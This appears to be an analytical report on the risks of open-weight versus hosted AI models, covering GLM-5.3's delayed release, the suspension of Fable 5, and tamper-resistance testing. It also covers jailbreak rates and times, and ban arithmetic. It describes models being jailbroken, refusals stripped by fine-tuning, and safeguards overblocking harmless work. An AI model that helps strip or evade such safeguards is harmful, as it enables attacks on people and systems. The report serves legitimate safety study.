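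Lambert also argues that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. This is less reassuring than Lambert suggests, because phishing gangs have for decades been good at getting people to click on links.

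Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, his April essay, had already granted that an open model at this level was a more complicated case than earlier scares. He was right to want a prediction that events could prove wrong, but he chose a poor test. He inferred what would have happened in April from what happened in September, when the partners in Project Glasswing had already been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for five months. A quiet September could mean that open models were never very dangerous, or that the head start had helped, as supporters of restricted access would expect.

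October is no easier to interpret, because a surge in disclosures does not show whether attackers or defenders found the flaws first, or whether they used open models. Also, not everyone on the other side had made the prediction that Lambert wanted to test. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had said only that the consequences "could be severe", which one calm month does not refute.

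### Terrorism, and defences that do not depend on secrecy

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as lone-actor violence and online propaganda, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism. Sceptics about AI-enabled terrorism add that terrorists tend to choose cheap, simple and reliable methods. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons but never showed a serious ability to use them, while other attackers killed people with knives and vehicles. If the hard part is making and delivering the weapon, a model that only supplies information would give terrorists little help.

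That history mostly predates capable AI, and it cannot show what a group without scientists would achieve with a model that helped at every stage. Even if such groups achieved little, more lone-actor violence would be bad enough. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a notice for the water industry, summarises an article in which Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism identifies significant gaps in AI safety that terrorists could exploit. This complicates both sides' arguments. If safeguards on hosted models are failing, terrorists have more to gain from AI than the sceptics think, but unrestricted open models add less to what terrorists could get anyway.

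In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to rely less on aligning models or stopping their spread, and to put more effort into resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from misuse. They call this the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also think people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this will limit the pace of its effects.

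Slow institutions limit the harm only if attackers are slow as well. A hospital may need years to replace old software, while a criminal can download a new model in an afternoon. The essay says that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. Restricting access to a dangerous model for several months would be consistent with that view, provided that people used the time to make repairs.

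### Concentrated power, and who profits from openness

Some supporters of open models would accept a measurable increase in danger to prevent a few institutions from controlling AI. Weidmann told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will be locked in forever. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the less sweeping argument that export controls, restricted releases and heavy-handed guardrails could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and divert money and political attention from repairing weak computer systems.

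The worry is also technical. Kapoor and colleagues observe that when many products depend on one model, they share its faults, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected computers across the industry because so many used chips from the same makers. Open models are easier to customise, so the products built on them may vary more. But the unrestricted models in circulation are only modest evidence of variety, since most descend from Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

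Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's veto over how people use it, but does not make those people equally powerful. A government with a data centre can run thousands of copies of a model that is too large for a home computer. Users also still depend on the few companies that can afford to train leading models. If those companies stopped publishing weights, everyone else would stay independent of them only as long as the old models remained useful.

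Kapoor and colleagues also think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialised hardware. Nvidia made the chips on which Meta trained Llama 2, and it can sell more chips to companies and individuals who run open models themselves. It therefore has a commercial reason to oppose restrictions on open models, whether or not they spread power.

Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate and hidden its complexities. Chinese developers gain customers and goodwill from open models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on a Saturday in June, and Lambert wrote in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) that the company seemed eager to take advantage of resentment over Anthropic's "silent safeguards on AI researchers". Lambert himself publishes open methods for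 training AI agents. Saxe used to work at Meta and has co-founded a security company, according to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*.

The marginal-risk framework had 25 authors, including employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, who said their views were not necessarily those of their employers. Their finding that open image models had already caused clear harm was inconvenient for companies that publish or host such models.

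## The case for open release with stronger safety work first

Some people agree with supporters of open release that open weights are valuable and will keep coming, and with critics that nobody can recall a dangerous model. They therefore want developers, before publishing a model, to find out what it will do once someone has removed its refusals, make the refusals harder to remove, and widen access in stages.

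Casper and colleagues believe a good future with AI will involve both open and closed models. They expect safety work to protect the benefits of open models too, since a serious incident could cause a backlash against all of them. But they write that a user can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive and tedious.

### What developers report doing

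Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups, ordered from a model's training data to its use after release. They also read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025, one per developer, to see which kinds of work each developer mentioned.

| Group of problems | Aim of the work | Developers that mentioned it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
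| Training data | Keep harmful knowledge out of the model from the start | 6 |
| Training methods | Make safeguards survive tampering | 0 |
| Evaluation | Measure what the model does after tampering | 1 |
| Deployment | Widen access in stages before publishing the weights | 0 |
| Monitoring | Trace where published models go and how people change them | 0 |

A developer may do safety work without reporting it, so the zero counts do not prove neglect. However, six is a generous count, because two of those developers wrote no more than three sentences on the subject, and some of the others described ordinary safety training rather than filtering of the original training data.

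OpenAI was the only developer that reported a tampering test, for its gpt-oss models. An ordinary safety test counts refusals, which is a weak measure of an open-weight model's safety because users can remove them. In a tampering test, the developer alters the model as a hostile user might, then measures what the altered model will do and how well.

Such tests are hard to do properly. People can change a model by training it further (fine-tuning), merging it with another or compressing it, and a safeguard that survives one of these methods may fail against another. Most researchers have tested only fine-tuning. They also have no agreed measure of resistance. Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker might complete thousands of training steps in minutes for tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands that many steps may still be weak.

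Who runs the test also matters. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but it is a good reason not to rely on developers' tests of their own defences. Without a standard test, a developer can also choose one that its model passes.

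### Letting people in gradually

A developer can offer a model to a few testers first, then to the public as a hosted model, and finally publish the weights. While the model is hosted, the developer can watch how people use it and change its plans. Casper and colleagues say that developers offering fine-tuning at this stage will typically not want to restrict the training examples, because they want to see what people will do to the model once they have the weights. This approach would probably catch careless misuse better than planned misuse, since an attacker who knows the weights are coming can wait for them.

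A developer can also publish only part of a model. In a split deployment, some of the network runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, so users cannot run the model without the developer. However, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers do not yet know how much harder it is to reconstruct a larger one. The model is also slower, because the two parts have to communicate for every piece of text it produces. Encrypting the weights is even further from practical use. Present methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while the leading open models have hundreds of billions. Casper and colleagues see these techniques as possible steps towards full release, but the developer would still have to decide whether to release the full model.

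After release, a developer might be able to find out how people have copied and altered its model. Researchers can hide a watermark in the weights to recognise copies under other names, but current watermarks may become undetectable when someone compresses, merges or fine-tunes the model, all of which are routine. They can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other, though tracing the models on a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer that knew how people had altered its last model would be better prepared to release the next one, although neither method would stop misuse.

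### Hadley's three proposals

Adam Hadley, who runs the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wants much the same thing. He first proposes that developers run safety benchmarks before release, with the results published. Specialists in each kind of harm would write the benchmarks, which would measure separately whether a model agrees to help and whether its help is any good. He wants international agreement on them within months. In his organisation's pilot, 27 models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about topics such as avoiding detection and planning operations. Hadley says this is because developers had built their guardrails around the questions they expected.

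Second, any developer that publishes the weights of a leading model should first try to remove its guardrails and publish the results. Hadley thinks a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether the guardrails can be removed, and knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. This criticism is slightly too harsh on OpenAI, given its work on gpt-oss, but fair to nearly every other developer.

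Hadley's third proposal would give duties to the companies between a published model and its users, including hosting platforms and inference providers. He singles out inference providers, which could check on customers who run altered models at scale. This makes more sense for very large models, which few people can run at home, than for small ones. But Hadley worries that someone in a permissive country could sell anyone access to a leading model without guardrails.

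### Z.ai's two weeks

The best practical example so far is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. In 2025 the company was one of four developers in the survey by Casper and colleagues whose documents mentioned none of the five kinds of safety work. On August 14, 2026, it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected", according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*.

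Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would give selected partners access first while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and would limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told them that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

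All subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the hosted GLM-5.3 model from the day it was announced, according to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*. The same report describes the aim of the extra safety work as limiting the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. This is difficult for any training method because attack and defence both begin with finding a flaw. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported for the German site KIberblick that the weights went online on August 28.

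Z.ai told Reuters that it had added protections that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, so the other protections and the verified-user scheme do not apply to anyone who downloads the model. Axios noted that Z.ai had acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

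The training does not seem to have held up well either. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Vonk (2026) puts the price of removing the safeguards at about $1,200 in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about Anthropic's analysis. Vonk usually argues for running models at home, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but his source, Anthropic, competes with Z.ai.

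It is harder to say whether the two weeks of extra work improved anything. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found that the safeguards on the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop attacks, so Z.ai was starting from weak safeguards. The model card for GLM-5.3 gives scores on 16 tests of ability, but no refusal scores from before or after the extra work and no result from a tampering test. Z.ai fell short of Hadley's standard because it delayed the release without publishing what outsiders needed to judge the delay.

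### What a short delay is good for

Two weeks is enough time for preliminary testing. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, began offering its Kimi K3 model on its own servers on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights on July 27. By July 23, CAISI and AISI had tested the hosted model on a small set of benchmarks and released preliminary results. One finding was that Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Moonshot still had four days to reconsider publishing the weights.

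A full outside assessment seems to take about three weeks. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights went online. Testers might work faster if a developer were waiting for the answer. Still, a developer that wants an outside opinion before releasing weights, which can't be undone, should probably allow a month or more, and should not announce the release date in advance.

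A short delay also gives defenders some extra time, but very little. Two weeks adds roughly a tenth to the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured between closed and open models in hacking ability. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for bugs may help more, because the scanning can continue after the weights are released.

Delaying a release also does not make a weak safeguard strong. Developers can quickly train a model to refuse more often, but they have to work on the original training data before the model exists. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so anything harmful that the base model had learned was already public. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability two weeks before release can postpone, publish anyway or cancel, but it cannot train a different model in time.

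### Whether a test changes the decision

If a developer runs the test Hadley asks for and finds that its model's guardrails can be removed in an afternoon, it still has to decide whether to publish the model, as it did before the test. People who want to keep dangerous models behind a provider's controls can fairly question the purpose of the test.

The objection works against a test that only checks whether the guardrails can be removed. Hadley thinks they probably can be on all open-weight models, so he already expects that result. But a test can also measure what the altered model can do, which varies a great deal. If the model gives little help beyond what a search engine offers, the developer can publish it even though the refusals are weak. If it gives much more, the developer can no longer say that it was relying on the refusals.

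In that second case, Hadley says the right response may be a controlled release or no release. Casper and colleagues also accept that publishing some models might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. For the most dangerous models, the middle view leads to the same conclusion as the case for provider control. But its supporters want evidence about each model first, and they expect most models to qualify for open release.

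### Losing users to laxer developers

Supporters of open models complain instead that strict developers will lose users to lax ones. Some of those users will be doing valuable work. Axios reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because guardrails prevented leading American models from helping. Casper and colleagues concede that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models.

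Some precautions, however, require little computing. In one experiment, filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although the filter also removed many harmless documents. Delay does not seem to deter users. GLM-5.3's model card recorded more than 410,000 downloads in a month. But Z.ai's safeguards were easy to bypass, so the model's popularity is not evidence that users would accept strong ones.

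Developers could also use their licences to pass on some responsibility. Z.ai's licence lets people fine-tune GLM-5.3 and use it commercially. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is a very mild version of Hadley's third proposal. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which have reputations to protect, and exempts the small providers in permissive countries that Hadley worries about.

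The more serious difficulty is that an attacker needs only one suitable model. If nine developers make their safeguards hard to remove and a tenth does not, the attacker will use the tenth developer's model, and the other nine developers' work helps only to the extent that their models are more capable. In September 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so Z.ai's standards mattered more for that risk than those of any stricter developer with a weaker model.

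## How well safeguards on hosted models hold

The case for keeping dangerous models behind a provider's controls depends on how well those controls work. They don't have to stop every attempt, but there is little point in withholding the weights if a hosted model is nearly as easy to misuse as a downloaded one.

### Defence in depth

Providers protect their strongest models with several safeguards, an approach they call defence in depth. Each safeguard misses some attacks, which the provider hopes another will catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model the company released in September, describes one such set of safeguards.

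OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts the company considers high-risk. A fast classifier also flags conversations about dangerous biology, chemistry or computer security and passes them to a slower model, which blocks any answer it classifies as forbidden. In riskier settings, another classifier monitors Astra's internal state as it writes. If the classifier detects signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to block it.

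Some attacks are hard to detect from a single conversation because a user can combine individually permissible steps into something harmful. To catch these attacks, a provider has to keep and review past conversations. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy had real downsides with customers. A provider that finds a pattern of misuse can watch the account more closely, restrict what it can do, or ban it.

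Vetted access relaxes the limits for people who have shown who they are and why they need it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows an attacker could use a software flaw. With the settings for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. That makes a vetted account worth stealing, and OpenAI counts compromised accounts among the threats it plans for. Individual members get the relaxed settings only if they turn on extra account security.

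Several layers of safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, but a harmful request that closely resembles ordinary laboratory work is hard for any layer to recognise.

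### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories. Two of them are "dual use", meaning they cover work that can serve either attack or defence.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Building ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, with the owner's permission | Block, until Anthropic can limit this work to trustworthy users |
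| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow |

Classifiers can't always categorize requests correctly, so Anthropic sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that look nearly harmless. It also means that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may yield only help that falls within the margin, such as finding a flaw that another model would have found anyway.

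A wider safety margin blocks more people doing ordinary work. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that the model and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Wrongful refusals also rose, from 1% of harmless requests to 4.7%. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a wider margin. Better training can reduce both kinds of mistake, and OpenAI reports that it did so on a broader set of difficult requests. But if the classifier's accuracy stays the same, moving the threshold for refusal reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

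Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and in the month before release it doubled the staff working on these safeguards. It has cited users' complaints about overly broad blocking as a sign of how strong the safeguards are. The complaints are weak evidence of this, because a poor classifier could also block a lot of harmless work.

### The suspension of Fable 5

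Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. The government may have prompted Amazon's warning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked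 Amazon for feedback on the model.

The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details.

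The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models without a government licence, and it applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

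### Whether the order was justified

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak, though it could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

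David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, blamed Anthropic. According to Nolan, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the administration would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

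Officials told Axios that they singled out Fable 5 because no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, so they did not regard the others as national security threats. This is the government's best argument. A small hole in a model's safeguards is more worrying when the model is very capable, because somebody may find a way to widen it.

Anthropic thought Amazon had found very little. In its own tests, several less capable models, including its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. Anthropic's first statement, on the evening of the order, had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the code. The fuller account makes Fable 5's safeguards look slightly worse, but it supports the claim that the jailbreak gave an attacker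 no special advantage.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day and need models to answer. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

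Anthropic probably had the stronger technical argument, although most of the public evidence comes from the company or from someone it chose to show the report. It is harder to say whether officials should have known this on June 12. They had a warning from a large technology company, a developer insisting that there was no problem, and less than a day to decide which to believe. A review by other agencies might have helped, but Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing that the order had not gone through one and that the law did not require it, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

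### The repair

According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on June 26. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, building on its work with officials on an executive order of June 2.

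Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often than before. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the same flaws, so the new classifier may not have deprived attackers of much, though it gave the government a fix it could point to.

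Anthropic says government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, Amazon's finding was not good evidence that Fable 5 was easy to misuse.

The episode does support one part of the case for hosted models, which is that the provider can act quickly. Anthropic withdrew a model from all its users within five hours of receiving the order, and it closed a reported hole in less than three weeks. However, the 99% figure applies to a single technique that Anthropic had studied closely, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against a new one.

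### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Anthropic's early version rates jailbreaks for computer attacks from 0, which is merely informational, to 4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

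- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique that is already public gets the top score.

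The sum of the four scores sets a minimum rating. Assessors may raise the rating, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a grave flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets an overall 0, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

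Amazon's finding would presumably rate at or near 0, if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same. Anthropic was unlikely to propose a scale on which it would rate badly, but the scale is a sensible way to decide which repairs are urgent. A company with ten reported jailbreaks should start with the one that gives attackers something new.

The scale is less useful for judging how safe the world is because, like marginal risk, the rating falls whenever the tools available elsewhere improve, even though attackers are then better equipped.

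A shared scale also does not settle who does the scoring. In June the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself, and they could have given Amazon's report different scores on the same form, though it would at least have been clear what they disagreed about. OpenAI is also working on a common rating system with industry partners, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

### How long experts need

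Providers want to prevent universal jailbreaks more than any other failure. AISI has tried to measure how hard these are to find by timing its own experts as they pose as attackers. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Further figures come from two sources. The first is *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the AISI team that does this work. The second is AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which The Decoder summarised in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

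| What AISI's experts attacked | Time they needed |
|---|---|
| A leading model, on biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later, on biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two providers, on biological misuse | About 30 minutes for one and 5 hours for the other |
| One model, on two kinds of request | About 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
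| GPT-5.5, on malicious hacking | 6 hours |

The rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours is a real improvement. AISI broke the earlier model with a technique that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. Davies attributes such gains to money and effort rather than more capable models. In data from a public competition to attack AI systems, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

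Protection is uneven because it depends on how much effort the provider puts into each subject, so a single safety score for a model would hide the gaps. A provider that works hard on biological weapons may leave other subjects almost unguarded, and AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI needed six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks that took the model several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

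A criminal gang could easily spend six hours on an attack, but these attackers were professional specialists, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", and it may be becoming less accurate. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, computing costs may matter more than the attacker's time.

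### Newer models

Fable 5 seems to have done much better. Before its launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak for hacking. Nobody had found one by June 30 either. The total is far more than the hours earlier models withstood, but it is hard to compare with AISI's figures because it combines many teams' work and Anthropic does not say how long any one team spent. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

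Outside research is partly consistent with this. Nicola Franco's laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 different harmful requests. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), it reported that both models resisted most attacks and that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successful attacks adapted after each failure, so testing a model only against a list of old jailbreaks could miss its weaknesses.

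OpenAI used such a list for part of its testing of GPT-6 Astra. With the classifiers switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts on computer security, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol 10.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. To reduce the chance that Astra had already trained on similar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in Astra's training.

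Four private firms also attacked Astra with its safeguards on, and saw more than a customer would about which layer had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to get past the company's policies and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company added mitigations.

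OpenAI searched for weaknesses with access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders don't have. Weaknesses remain, but this suggests they are hard to find from outside. OpenAI reports its effort in computing time, an estimated 200,000 processor-hours for one part of the search, so Astra can't be placed in AISI's table.

### Fine-tuning services

A provider with excellent classifiers may still sell a fine-tuning service that customers can use to weaken the model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023, and researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning services were still open to misuse. In December 2025, AISI still listed fine-tuning access as a source of weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

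When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider still runs it and can keep its classifiers and monitoring in place, though some of these safeguards may need extra work. OpenAI trains the classifiers that read a model's internal state separately for each model, because the patterns in that state differ between models. Fine-tuning could plausibly change those patterns too, so a classifier built for the original model might miss misuse of the fine-tuned one. The safest choice is not to offer fine-tuning on the most dangerous models, but businesses that want to adapt them would lose that option.

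### What a ban is worth

Attackers rarely stop after one refusal. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which AISI's team sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts before it complied. A safeguard that blocks nearly every attempt may therefore still fail against a persistent attacker, unless something limits how often they can try.

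If a safeguard has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that each failed attempt also carries a 20% chance of a permanent ban. An attempt then has three possible results:

- It succeeds, with a probability of 1%.
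- It fails and the provider bans the attacker, with a probability of 99% × 20%, or 19.8%.
- It fails and the attacker can try again, with a probability of 79.2%.

In an invented example, each attempt to get past the safeguards has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 19.8% chance of getting the account banned. If the attacker continues until one of these happens, the chance of ever succeeding is 1 ÷ (1 + 19.8), or about 5%, and an account lasts about five attempts on average. Without bans, the provider would have to cut the success rate of each attempt from 1% to about 0.05%, a twentyfold improvement, to keep the attacker's chance at 5% over 100 attempts. A provider might therefore do better to catch more of the people who fail than to perfect its classifiers.

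Attackers can undo much of this by opening new accounts. An attacker who can open 20 accounts, one after another, is back to a 63% chance of success. Bans therefore work only as well as the checks that keep banned people from returning, such as proof of identity. Someone who buys jailbroken access from a reseller doesn't have to risk their own account.

Real attempts are not independent either. If 1% of jailbreaks always worked and the rest never did, someone who repeated one jailbreak 100 times would have a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. But a person with a working jailbreak would never fail, so a ban triggered by failures would never catch them, and they could share it with others who wouldn't fail either. The provider would have to detect the successes by reviewing past conversations or paying researchers to report what they find.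 Attackers who learn from each refusal, by contrast, improve their chances as they go. OpenAI allows for this in some of its tests by counting a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

A wide safety margin also makes bans harder to use, because it blocks some harmless requests. If every blocked request carried a 20% chance of a ban, a harmless programmer who set off ten false alarms would have an 89% chance of losing their account. Providers therefore can't punish every blocked request so harshly. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", and may review an account, tighten its limits or suggest that the user apply for vetted access before it considers a ban.

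No provider can ban an attacker who runs a model on private hardware, so the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success reaches 63% after 100 attempts and passes 99% after 500, which a computer can make overnight. An attacker who can change the weights can remove the safeguards directly, without a jailbreak.

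## Whether safety training survives changes to the weights

A model may fail to explain how to grow a dangerous virus because it has learned to decline such requests, or because it never learned the method. A user can't easily tell which. But a little fine-tuning may be enough to get an answer from a model that has learned to decline, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge would have to be taught it first.

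Most research on protecting open-weight models has focused on making refusals harder to remove, and it has mostly failed. A smaller body of research focuses on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, which looks more promising for biology than for hacking.

### Why refusals are shallow

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model declines the harmful requests in a set of examples. The model only has to recognise this sort of request and respond with an apology, which takes a much smaller change than losing, say, the chemistry it would need to answer. The training doesn't push the model to forget the chemistry, and the developer wouldn't want it to, because students and pharmacists need the same facts.

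*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who call the result of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that have hardly changed. Further training on a few examples of a related task can bring a hidden ability back.

This helps explain why Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples in 2023 to undo safety training that had used thousands or millions. Ten examples could not have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo much about weapons or fraud, but they only had to change whether it used what it had already learned. This may also explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. When a company trains a model on its own documents, the training does nothing to preserve a thin layer of behaviour that those documents never involve.

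### TamperBench

Researchers had lacked a standard test of tamper resistance, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built one in *TamperBench*. They ran it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the largest of which had about 8 billion weights. Five were versions of a single Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

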